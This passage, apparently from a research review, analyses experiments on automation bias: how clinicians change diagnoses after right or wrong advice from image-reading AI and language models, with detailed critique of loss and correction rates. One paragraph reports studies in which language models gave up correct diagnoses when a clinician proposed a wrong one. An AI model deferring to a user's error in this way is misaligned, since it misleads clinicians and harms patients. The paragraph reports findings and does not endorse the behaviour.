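Lyell and colleagues used the test differently, pairing each student's result when the alerts were incorrect with the same student's result without software. Because they were testing five hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05. They did not calculate p-values for the totals across scenarios, since each student contributed several results.

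The same problem affects any study in which each clinician answers many cases, including Goddard's. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent answers is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of answers per clinician and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same clinician. With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, Goddard's 520 cases would be equivalent to about 179 independent ones. The confidence interval for her 5.2% would run from about 2% to 8.5%.

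Answers to the same case are also related, as McKibbon's question on gum disease illustrates. Recruiting more doctors would give a better estimate for that question, but it would not show how doctors respond to other questions. Multilevel models account for this with one term for each clinician's tendency to switch and another for how often each case leads clinicians to switch. They work best with many clinicians and many cases, and an experiment with 26 doctors and 20 cases has few of either.

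Many studies use simpler methods that solve only part of the problem. Fogliato and colleagues calculated uncertainty by resampling radiologists instead of individual answers, which accounts for differences between radiologists but not between X-rays. McKibbon compared the two search screens within each physician and, separately, within each question. Huang and colleagues took the majority vote of each group of doctors on every case and compared its accuracy with the AI's. This leaves one answer per case for McNemar's test but hides how much the doctors differed.

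## Experiments with advice on images and traces

Many electrocardiograph machines print a suggested diagnosis next to the trace, so doctors used computer interpretations long before image-reading AI. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues found that doctors agreed with wrong interpretations more often when they could see them than when they read the trace alone. In a 2018 experiment by Bond and colleagues, wrong automated diagnoses lowered the accuracy of both experts and non-experts, according to Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*.

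Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms had mixed effects. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that wrong prompts made readers more likely to miss cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues later separated readers by ability. Prompts raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the weaker readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best, according to figures cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026). The gain was on relatively easy cancers and the loss on difficult ones, so a single average would have hidden both.

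### A smaller error but more negative switches

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to be reliable. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, needs at least 25% tumour cells. Overestimates usually do more harm than underestimates, because they can lead the laboratory to test an unsuitable sample and miss a mutation that would have changed the treatment.

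*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 experts each estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images of breast and bowel cancers. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. They first made the estimates without AI, and two weeks later they estimated the same images again with the AI's figure and the cells it had detected on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran on half of the images in each round. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same experiment further.

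The AI was a real cell detector, so its mistakes were realistic. The researchers had trained it on only one of the three image collections they used. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made errors in both directions on the rest.

With the AI, the experts' error relative to the reference value fell from 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points, averaged over the images with and without the countdown. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold, and found more negative switches than positive ones. Of the 560 aided estimates, 38 had moved to the wrong side after wrong advice, and 29 had moved to the correct side after correct advice.

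An invented example with two images shows how this can happen.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True share of tumour cells | 60% | 30% |
| First estimate | 35% | 28% |
| AI's estimate | 60% | 15% |
| Final estimate | 48% | 21% |
| Error before and after advice | 25 points, then 12 | 2 points, then 9 |
| Side of the 25% threshold | Right both times | Right, then wrong |

The average error falls from 13.5 points to 10.5, but the only decision that changes goes from right to wrong. This can happen because an expert's estimate can move much closer to the true value without crossing the threshold, while a small move near the threshold can make a right decision wrong.

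The final estimates in the 38 negative switches were 23.6 points from the reference value on average, about twice the average error for all aided estimates, so not all of these switches were near misses.

A laboratory deciding whether to sequence a sample only needs to know whether the estimate is above or below the test's threshold. With a different threshold, the same 560 estimates would give a different number of switches but the same average error. The rate of negative switches, 6.8% of all estimates, is therefore hard to interpret. Rosbach and colleagues point out that it falls within Goddard's range of 6% to 11% and suggest that automation bias is fairly robust across medical settings. With another threshold or a more accurate AI, the rate could easily have fallen outside that range.

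The excess of negative switches could also be due to chance. McNemar's statistic for 38 and 29 is 1.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, even before allowing for the 20 estimates that each expert made. The counts also leave out anyone who crossed the threshold away from the AI's answer, so the difference of nine may not equal the change in accuracy.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the experts as reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, because the experts did so only 67 times. But the paper does not report how often the AI and the expert were on opposite sides of the threshold, so we cannot tell what share of the disagreements those 67 represent or calculate the correction and loss rates.

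### Estimates made two weeks apart

Some of the 67 switches were probably background switching, since a pathologist might well estimate 28% one day and 22% two weeks later. Nobody made both sets of estimates unaided, so the experiment does not show how many of the 67 were background switches.

When an expert moves from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one although the AI was right, the advice is unlikely to be the cause. Rosbach and colleagues left these cases out, but they have published the individual responses, so other researchers could count them. The count would give a rough idea of how often experts switch to a wrong answer for reasons other than the advice.

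The same problem affects their measure of how strongly the AI influenced the experts. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted mixture, and found a weight of 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's figure. They interpret the 0.44 as anchoring, a pull towards whatever number a person has been given.

However, a second estimate made without any AI would also tend to resemble the AI's figure, because both follow the true percentage. If experts who never saw that figure made errors independent of the AI's and similar in size, the model would still give the first estimate and the AI's figure a weight of a little under a half each. An expert's consistent habits, such as always guessing high, would shift some of the AI's weight to the first estimate. The true influence of the advice could therefore be well below 0.44.

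It was probably not zero, since the average error fell by 2.4 points. But everyone did the unaided round first, so practice may account for part of that improvement.

### Changes made on the spot

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recorded dermatologists' ratings before and after AI advice in a single session. The 223 participants, most of them recruited through the German professional association, each rated 24 skin lesions on a sliding scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The AI's rating then appeared next to their own, and they could move the slider or leave it. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers had made it wrong on five randomly chosen lesions.

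Küper and colleagues published counts for all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, as Hedman and colleagues did for their eardrum photographs. Participants in the two experiments started with almost the same accuracy but then behaved very differently.

| | Skin lesions | Eardrums |
|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 64% | 64% |
| Advice right | 79% | 86% |
| Correction rate | 10% | 51% |
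| Loss rate | 14% | 54% |
| Right answers abandoned after right advice | 0.2% | 9% |
| Net gain | 1.0 point | 6.8 points |

(The eardrum figures come from the published counts, which do not quite match the accuracy that Hedman and colleagues report.)

In 5,352 cases, the dermatologists changed a wrong answer to a right one 142 times and a right answer to a wrong one 88 times. They failed to correct a wrong answer after right advice 1,245 times, or about 15 times for every right answer they abandoned after wrong advice. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 79% of the time instead of 65%.

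The results may differ partly because the dermatologists were judging lesions in their own specialty, whereas the eardrum experiment recruited primary care doctors and medical students. The dermatologists could also see their first answer on the slider and had to move the slider deliberately to change it. Participants in the eardrum experiment classified all the photographs again in a new order, which made it easier to give a different answer without meaning to.

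Dermatologists abandoned only 6 of the 2,853 right answers that the AI agreed with, which supports this last explanation. Background switching seems to have been very rare when the advice came immediately, though the AI's agreement may also have reassured people who would otherwise have changed their answers. Background switching cannot explain the whole difference between the experiments, because the gaps in the correction and loss rates are far larger than 9 points.

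Some of the dermatologists' switches were also not full reversals. Küper and colleagues counted a rating as right if it was 61 or more for a malignant lesion, or 40 or less for a benign one. Ratings in between counted as wrong for either kind of lesion. A dermatologist who moved a malignant lesion from 65 to 58 therefore made a negative switch, although the new rating still leaned towards cancer.

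The loss rate was higher than the correction rate, even though the dermatologists moved their ratings slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. The five lesions with wrong advice happened to be harder. Before seeing the advice, dermatologists were right on 51% of those ratings, compared with 67% of the others. Their right answers on the harder lesions may have been closer to the cut-off, where a small move was enough to make them wrong.

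The AI had to be right about 71% of the time to avoid lowering the dermatologists' accuracy, according to the break-even formula adjusted for this overlap in errors. It was right 79% of the time, not far above that threshold, so the net gain was only one point.

### Heatmaps and stated diagnoses

An image-reading tool can provide a heatmap of the areas it relied on as well as a diagnosis. Rainey and colleagues tested these two kinds of advice in sequence, using the X-ray AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. They gave three randomly selected examinations to each of 94 participants, 54 of them student radiographers and 40 qualified. For each image in an examination, participants decided whether there was any pathology, saw the AI's heatmap and decided again. After the last image, they saw the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination, with a percentage confidence, and made a final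 decision.

| Share of decisions that were right | No advice | After the heatmap | After the stated diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Pathology present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap did not help even when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 3.5 points after readers saw the heatmap and by another 1.3 after they saw the diagnosis. The fall after the heatmap was statistically significant in examinations with pathology. Rainey and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be too coarse to show a reader what the AI found. Highlighting normal bone could also distract a reader who had already spotted a fracture elsewhere.

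The rise after the stated diagnosis is harder to interpret, because the first two columns show decisions about single images and the last shows decisions about whole examinations. A fracture may be visible from only some angles, so people should do better once they have seen every view. The researchers asked participants for a decision after showing them all the images again and before revealing the AI's diagnosis. That decision would have been a much better baseline, but the researchers left it out of the analysis.

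This may be why the participants finished with an accuracy of 60.6%, slightly above the AI's 57.1%. They also had a real chance of outperforming the AI because their strengths partly complemented its strengths. Before any advice, they were more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right.

Rainey and colleagues report only the net change in a group's accuracy, which rose 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell 4.8 points when it was wrong, so their figures do not show how many people changed their minds.

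The participants' own reports suggest that negative switches offset many of the positive ones. Students said that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, and qualified radiographers in 19.3%. If the reports were accurate, the students' net gain of 4.4 points on these yes-or-no questions would have consisted of roughly 19 positive and 14 negative switches per 100 decisions. The radiographers' net gain of 7.5 points would have consisted of about 13 and 6. These estimates are very rough because of the problem with the baseline.

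Specialists may switch far less. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) gave 18 examinations each to 12 radiographers with extra training in writing diagnostic reports. Only two said they would change their minds in response to all of the AI's feedback, which the researchers reported as 0.7%. They had little reason to switch, because the AI's diagnosis matched the group's majority view on 26 of the 30 examinations. The researchers also used that majority view as the correct answer, so the experiment could not detect cases where the AI was right and most of the radiographers were wrong.

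### Right advice compared with wrong advice

Some striking figures on wrong advice come from experiments that did not measure switching. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A simulated AI suggested a category for each mammogram. According to Sánchez, its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

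| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings after right suggestions | Right ratings after wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The difference of 36.8 percentage points combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it doesn't measure how often wrong suggestions made radiologists abandon a correct decision. The 82.3% includes ratings that the radiologists would have got wrong without the AI. The 45.5% comes from different mammograms, and some of the wrong ratings would have been wrong anyway. These effects can't be separated because nobody recorded a rating without a suggestion.

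The harm depends on how accurate the radiologists would have been without the AI. For each assumed accuracy on the 12 mammograms, the table shows the minimum share of correct ratings they could have lost.

| Assumed accuracy without advice | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 9% |
| 65% | 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 75% | 43% |

The loss is large for the least experienced radiologists under any of these assumptions, but for the most experienced it could be anywhere from slight to severe. Comparing the groups is also difficult because the most experienced radiologists were probably more accurate to begin with, so they might have given more correct ratings after wrong suggestions even if they were just as ready to follow the AI.

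Having readers assess the same cases without AI removes much of this uncertainty. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it, so at least 12 of the 19 correct ratings (63%) were lost. Very experienced readers gave 19 unremarkable ratings both with and without the AI.

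These numbers are small, and a reader who moved one step up the rating scale had only become less certain that the scan was clear. The total for the experienced readers may also have stayed the same because switches in opposite directions cancelled out. Even so, the comparison shows how the same readers' ratings of the same scans changed, which the mammogram experiment could not show.

Gaube and colleagues also compared right and wrong advice in a 2021 experiment, described in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*. They showed chest X-rays to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written advice, supposedly from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Roy and colleagues note that humans wrote all of it. The doctors rated the quality of the advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

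Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, especially among the doctors who were not radiologists. The doctors again saw the advice together with the image, so the experiment does not show how many reversed a correct diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues observe that doctors normally review a case before asking a colleague about it and can then discuss the answer, which is harder with an automated system.

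*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 223 physicians and nurses, a different group from the 223 dermatologists. They judged from photographs of chronic wounds whether moisture had softened the skin at the edge. They first assessed images without AI, then made 1,338 decisions with its recommendations. In an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same experiment, with 210 participants, Kücking and colleagues report that half of the recommendations were wrong and that nobody had warned the participants about this.

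Kücking and colleagues report that participants were ten times more likely to decide correctly when the recommendation was right. That figure is an odds ratio, and reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the difference. In the earlier analysis, participants agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations, counting each "not sure" as half an agreement. If they were right about 60% of the time after wrong advice, an odds ratio of 10 would mean they were right about 94% of the time after correct advice, or roughly one and a half times as often.

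The odds ratio, like the fall in the mammogram experiment, compares right advice with wrong advice, so it does not measure how many correct decisions people abandoned. The comparison with the unaided images is a better measure of the tool's overall value, and Kücking and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the harm they caused seems to have roughly cancelled out the help from the correct ones.

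## Experiments with advice from language models

An image-reading tool gives the clinician a label, a number or a marked area, while a language model's output can include an argument for its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to diagnose 20 radiology cases. When they prompted it to reason step by step, its answers averaged 189 words.

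Text of that length can be right in some places and wrong in others, so Spitzer and colleagues judged each diagnosis and its explanation separately. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was also right, and 94.0% if it was wrong. Mistakes in the explanation evidently did little to stop them from accepting a correct diagnosis. Loss and correction rates don't capture this kind of error because they count each piece of advice as either right or wrong.

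Many people worry that fluent, confident prose is more persuasive than a label. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. An experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues comes fairly close. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on models that give second opinions, the experiment found that explanations written by a model made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

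A doctor can also question a language model, which might expose a weak argument. But the doctor's own view can sway the model's reply, so the reply is not an independent check. *ROUNDS* (2026) tested how models that had given the right diagnosis responded when someone suggested a wrong one. When the suggestion was attributed to a clinician, GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones and withdrew another 43 without replacing them. When the same suggestion was attributed to a layperson, it replaced 15 and withdrew 5. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models on 61 cases and found that they moved towards the clinician's view whether it was right or wrong. A doctor with a wrong diagnosis could therefore talk the model out of good advice and lose a chance to be corrected. None of the experiments below measured how often that happens.

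### Switches counted in both directions

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both the correction rate and the loss rate. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model (Llama-4 Scout in this experiment) to answer from the passages it finds.

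Forty-six physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After choosing an answer, they saw CORA's choice and up to five cited passages. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's choice, then kept or changed their own. CORA gave only the letter of an answer, so the experiment tested advice that came with sources but no argument. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

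The physicians made 736 pairs of decisions. In 110 pairs they switched from a wrong decision to a correct one, and in 23 they switched from a correct decision to a wrong one. Accuracy rose 11.8 points, from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of its answers.

The correction rate was 64% (110 of 171) and the loss rate was 35% (17 of 48). The other six negative switches came after correct advice, so background switching was probably rare. With these rates, the break-even advice accuracy was between 50% and 60%, depending on how CORA's errors would overlap with the physicians' if CORA were less accurate.

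Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support the advice | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, advice right: corrected | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, advice wrong: abandoned the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

A cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without answering the question, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians often failed to notice this. They call such a citation potentially more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

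However, the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already persuaded may have read the passages more generously. The numbers are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall loss rate is wide, from about 22% to 49%. In ordinary practice, doctors don't have to rate every source before deciding, so they may check less carefully than these physicians did.

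Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, also counted switches in both directions. They found 435 from a wrong diagnosis to a correct one and none from correct to wrong. In their experiment, 42 orthopaedic physicians in China diagnosed 40 written cases, each of a different rare disease. Later the same day, the physicians diagnosed the cases again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave a main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale. Accuracy across the 1,680 pairs of diagnoses rose from 48% to 74%.

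Few of these physicians had a correct diagnosis to abandon, so the absence of negative switches does not show that they were immune to wrong advice. The model's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, and most of the physicians had already got those four wrong. The paper does not report how many had got them right. If there were only five chances to abandon a correct diagnosis, and the true rate of doing so was the same as in the dermatology experiment, the probability of seeing no negative switches would still be about one in nine.

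More surprisingly, nobody abandoned any of the 808 right answers for any other reason. The marking was so strict that a small change of wording could have made a right answer wrong. The model agreed with most of the right answers, which may have discouraged the physicians from reconsidering them, and the physicians may also have remembered what they had written a few hours earlier.

The correction rate was roughly 50% to 60%, depending on how many of the physicians' first errors were in the four cases the model got wrong. The physicians missed at least 269 corrections, and their final accuracy was well below the model's 90%. No group repeated the cases without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them twice.

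In one of the four cases, the model's advice helped even though its main diagnosis was wrong. The patient had asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a rare disorder that restricts the growth of the ribcage, and the model listed it among its alternative diagnoses. Most of the senior physicians diagnosed this patient incorrectly before reading the suggestions and correctly afterwards.

### Deliberate errors

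The orthopaedic physicians saw too little wrong advice to show how they would respond to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting errors themselves. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers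 Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Main diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points for the reasoning score (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the main diagnosis. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the reasoning score also included marks for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis and for choosing sensible next steps. A flawed recommendation could therefore lower the score without changing anyone's diagnosis.

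Nobody recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and no group worked without the model, so the trial compared only accuracy. As in the mammogram experiment, the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. Using the same symbols as before, and the same assumptions about when people switch,

accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice = *hl* + (1 − *h*)*c*.

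This is an average of the loss rate and the correction rate, weighted by how often physicians are right and wrong on their own. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group was right about 62% of the time on the flawed ones, and the groups differed on those cases by about 29 points, twice the difference over all six.

We cannot separate the two rates without knowing *h*, but we can set an upper limit on the loss rate. If correct recommendations did no harm, physicians alone would have been right at most 90.5% of the time. A drop from 90.5% to 62% would mean they lost about 32% of their right answers, or about 40% using the adjusted difference. If they would have been less accurate alone, the loss rate was lower. These figures include physicians who never looked at the recommendations, so the rate among those who read them could have been higher.

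The trial shows that a 20-hour course was not enough to prevent the harm, but it cannot show whether the course reduced it, because every participant had taken it. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw ratings of the recommendations' likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. This trial did not count switches either.

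### Seeing the model's reasoning

Doctors might be better at spotting a model's mistakes if they could follow its reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues tested this in late 2025 with 101 American radiologists and a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no advice, and the other three saw GPT-4's answers in different formats.

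| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.)

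Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise and override GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw little or no explanation.

Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned that way. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right, but they found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference.

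The ranked list looks the most dangerous, and the researchers suggest that seeing five named options may have stopped radiologists from thinking of others. But GPT-4's advice was wrong on partly different cases in each format, and some of the wrong diagnoses may have been more tempting than others. Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 might have reached it without the advice. The experiment used separate groups and recorded no diagnosis before the advice, so we cannot calculate loss or correction rates.

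Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, did record physicians' diagnoses before showing them advice. They asked 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists, to diagnose five patients each from real admission records. For each patient, the physician gave one diagnosis unaided, a second after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a third after reading the model's reasoning.

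The suggestions raised the less experienced doctors' scores enough that they no longer differed significantly from the haematologists'. The haematologists did not improve significantly. Reading the model's reasoning added no significant benefit for anyone.

Yu and colleagues called a list "biased" if it did not include the right diagnosis. In an earlier test on 158 records, a preview version of the same model left out the right diagnosis about 30% of the time. The odds that a physician's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times as high after a biased list as after a list with the right diagnosis. The confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the size of that ratio is very uncertain.

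We can also learn little about negative switches from this comparison, because the researchers put unchanged answers in the same category as answers that got worse. We would need separate counts to calculate a loss rate. The diagnosis's absence from the list deprived the less experienced doctors of most of their potential gain, and seeing the model's reasoning did not restore it.

After the researchers revealed the true diagnosis, physicians gave biased lists lower ratings for usefulness. These ratings therefore do not show whether physicians could recognise bad advice before they knew the diagnosis.

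### Advice during the consultation

In all these experiments, the researchers had prepared the case before the doctor saw it. In a real consultation, the doctor decides what to ask, and a tool that listens can only work with the answers. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied such a tool with 13 family doctors in Madrid. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the tool.

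Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. A separate system, running on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, used the conversation to generate possible diagnoses with brief reasons, as well as questions to ask and examinations to carry out. For each consultation, the researchers randomly assigned whether these suggestions were shown on the screen or hidden. The doctors could not look anything up in either case. The consultations took place in April and May 2025, but the paper appeared in September 2026.

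At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% of those without. The first diagnosis was right in 56.4% of consultations with visible suggestions and 50.8% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. As with Friedman's lists, counting a right diagnosis anywhere on the list as a success probably understates the harm from wrong advice.

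The hidden suggestions are a useful control because they show how often doctors would have agreed with the tool without seeing it. The paper does not report the accuracy of the first diagnosis separately for right and wrong suggestions, but we can estimate it by counting a match with a correct suggestion as a correct diagnosis.

| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right: doctor's first diagnosis right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
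| Tool wrong: doctor's first diagnosis right | About 6 of 51 (12%) | About 14 of 47 (30%) |
| Tool wrong: doctor gave the tool's diagnosis | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis as the tool 40% of the time even when its suggestion was hidden, so the tool probably did not mislead doctors in all 29 of the consultations in the last row. The rate was about 17 points higher when doctors could see the suggestion, which Cusacovich and colleagues describe as a possible sign of over-reliance. The difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval for the adjusted difference, −2.7 to 36.8 points).

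The second row suggests a more serious problem. If the two sets of consultations were equally difficult, at least 60% of the doctors who would have been right alone were wrong after seeing a wrong suggestion, and at least 49% of those who would have been wrong alone were right after seeing a correct one. These are minimum loss and correction rates, like those estimated from Lyell's experiment. Individual switches can't be counted because the doctors did not record a diagnosis before the suggestions appeared.

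The estimated loss is based on a comparison of 6 right answers with 14, so the true loss could easily be much smaller. The two sets of consultations may also have differed in difficulty. Visible suggestions could change what the doctor asked, and therefore the information the tool received and whether its final suggestion was right. If a doctor forgets to ask about a crucial symptom, both the doctor and the tool are likely to be wrong, which may explain much of the 40%.

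The benefit was concentrated in the most difficult quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points. In the easiest quarter, accuracy fell by 8 points. The net-gain formula predicts this pattern, but the researchers defined difficulty by how well the doctors without suggestions did in the same experiment. Cases on which those doctors did well by chance would therefore count as easy and make the tool look worse.

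### What a more accurate model would change

None of these experiments used a model released in the second half of 2026. A better model would be wrong less often, which would increase the net gain if doctors responded to its advice in the same way. Suppose the dermatology system had used GPT-5 instead of Llama-4 Scout. The researchers took the experiment's questions from a larger set, on which GPT-5 was right 93% of the time. If the correction and loss rates had stayed the same and the model's errors had become proportionally rarer, the physicians would have made about 122 corrections instead of 110. Their losses after wrong advice would have fallen from 17 to about 10, and the net gain would have risen from 11.8 points to about 14.5.

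The tool in the Madrid experiment had more room for improvement, because it was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations. If it had been right 90% of the time, and doctors' accuracy after each kind of suggestion, right or wrong, had not changed, their first diagnosis would have been right about 75% of the time instead of 56%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the extra cases a better model solved would tend to be hard for doctors too.

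The results of Qazi's first trial depend much less on the model's accuracy, because the researchers chose how often it would be wrong. The results show how physicians responded to plausible errors, and a newer model could still make such errors. The dermatology physicians' loss rate of 35% is close to the 34% estimated for Goddard's general practitioners, who used a simulated prescribing tool more than a decade earlier. The tasks and doctors were so different that the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to think that clinicians have become better at resisting wrong advice.

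The loss rate could even rise as models improve, if the obvious errors disappear first. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who were right received wrong advice 48 times, and in 25 of those cases they saw no citation that supported it. If a better system eliminated those 25 errors and left only the 23 that seemed well supported, negative switches after wrong advice would fall only from 17 to 15, and the loss rate would rise from 35% to 65%.

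## What raises or lowers negative switching

After wrong advice, the dermatologists judging skin lesions abandoned 14% of their correct answers, Goddard's general practitioners abandoned about a third, and the participants judging eardrums abandoned 54%. Differences in study design explain some of this variation, but the clinicians, the cases and the way a tool presents its advice probably matter too. Researchers studying these influences have often counted every change of mind, because negative switches are too rare to compare between small groups. Those counts are hard to interpret, because anything that makes clinicians follow advice more readily may increase both corrections and negative switches.

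Goddard tested most of the influences below against both counts.

| Influence | All changes of prescription | Negative switches |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence in the first prescription | More | Not tested separately |
| More trust in this particular tool | More | More, but possibly by chance (p = 0.07) |
| More trust in such tools generally | No significant difference | No significant difference |
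| Less clinical experience | More | More, but possibly by chance (p = 0.07) |
| More frequent use of such tools | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Harder cases | More, but possibly by chance (p = 0.06) | No significant difference |

The p-values in the table are one-sided, so they test only for a difference in the direction Goddard expected. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.14 for the effects of trust and experience on negative switches. Goddard compared 117 changes of prescription but only 27 negative switches, so she could easily have missed a real effect on negative switches.

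### Confidence

The doctors in Goddard's study rated their confidence in each prescription on a six-point scale. Those who changed any prescriptions had given an average rating of 3.76 to the ones they changed and 4.5 to the ones they kept. Changing the least confident decisions makes sense if they are more often wrong, and here they probably were, since the doctors were both less confident and less accurate on the hard cases.

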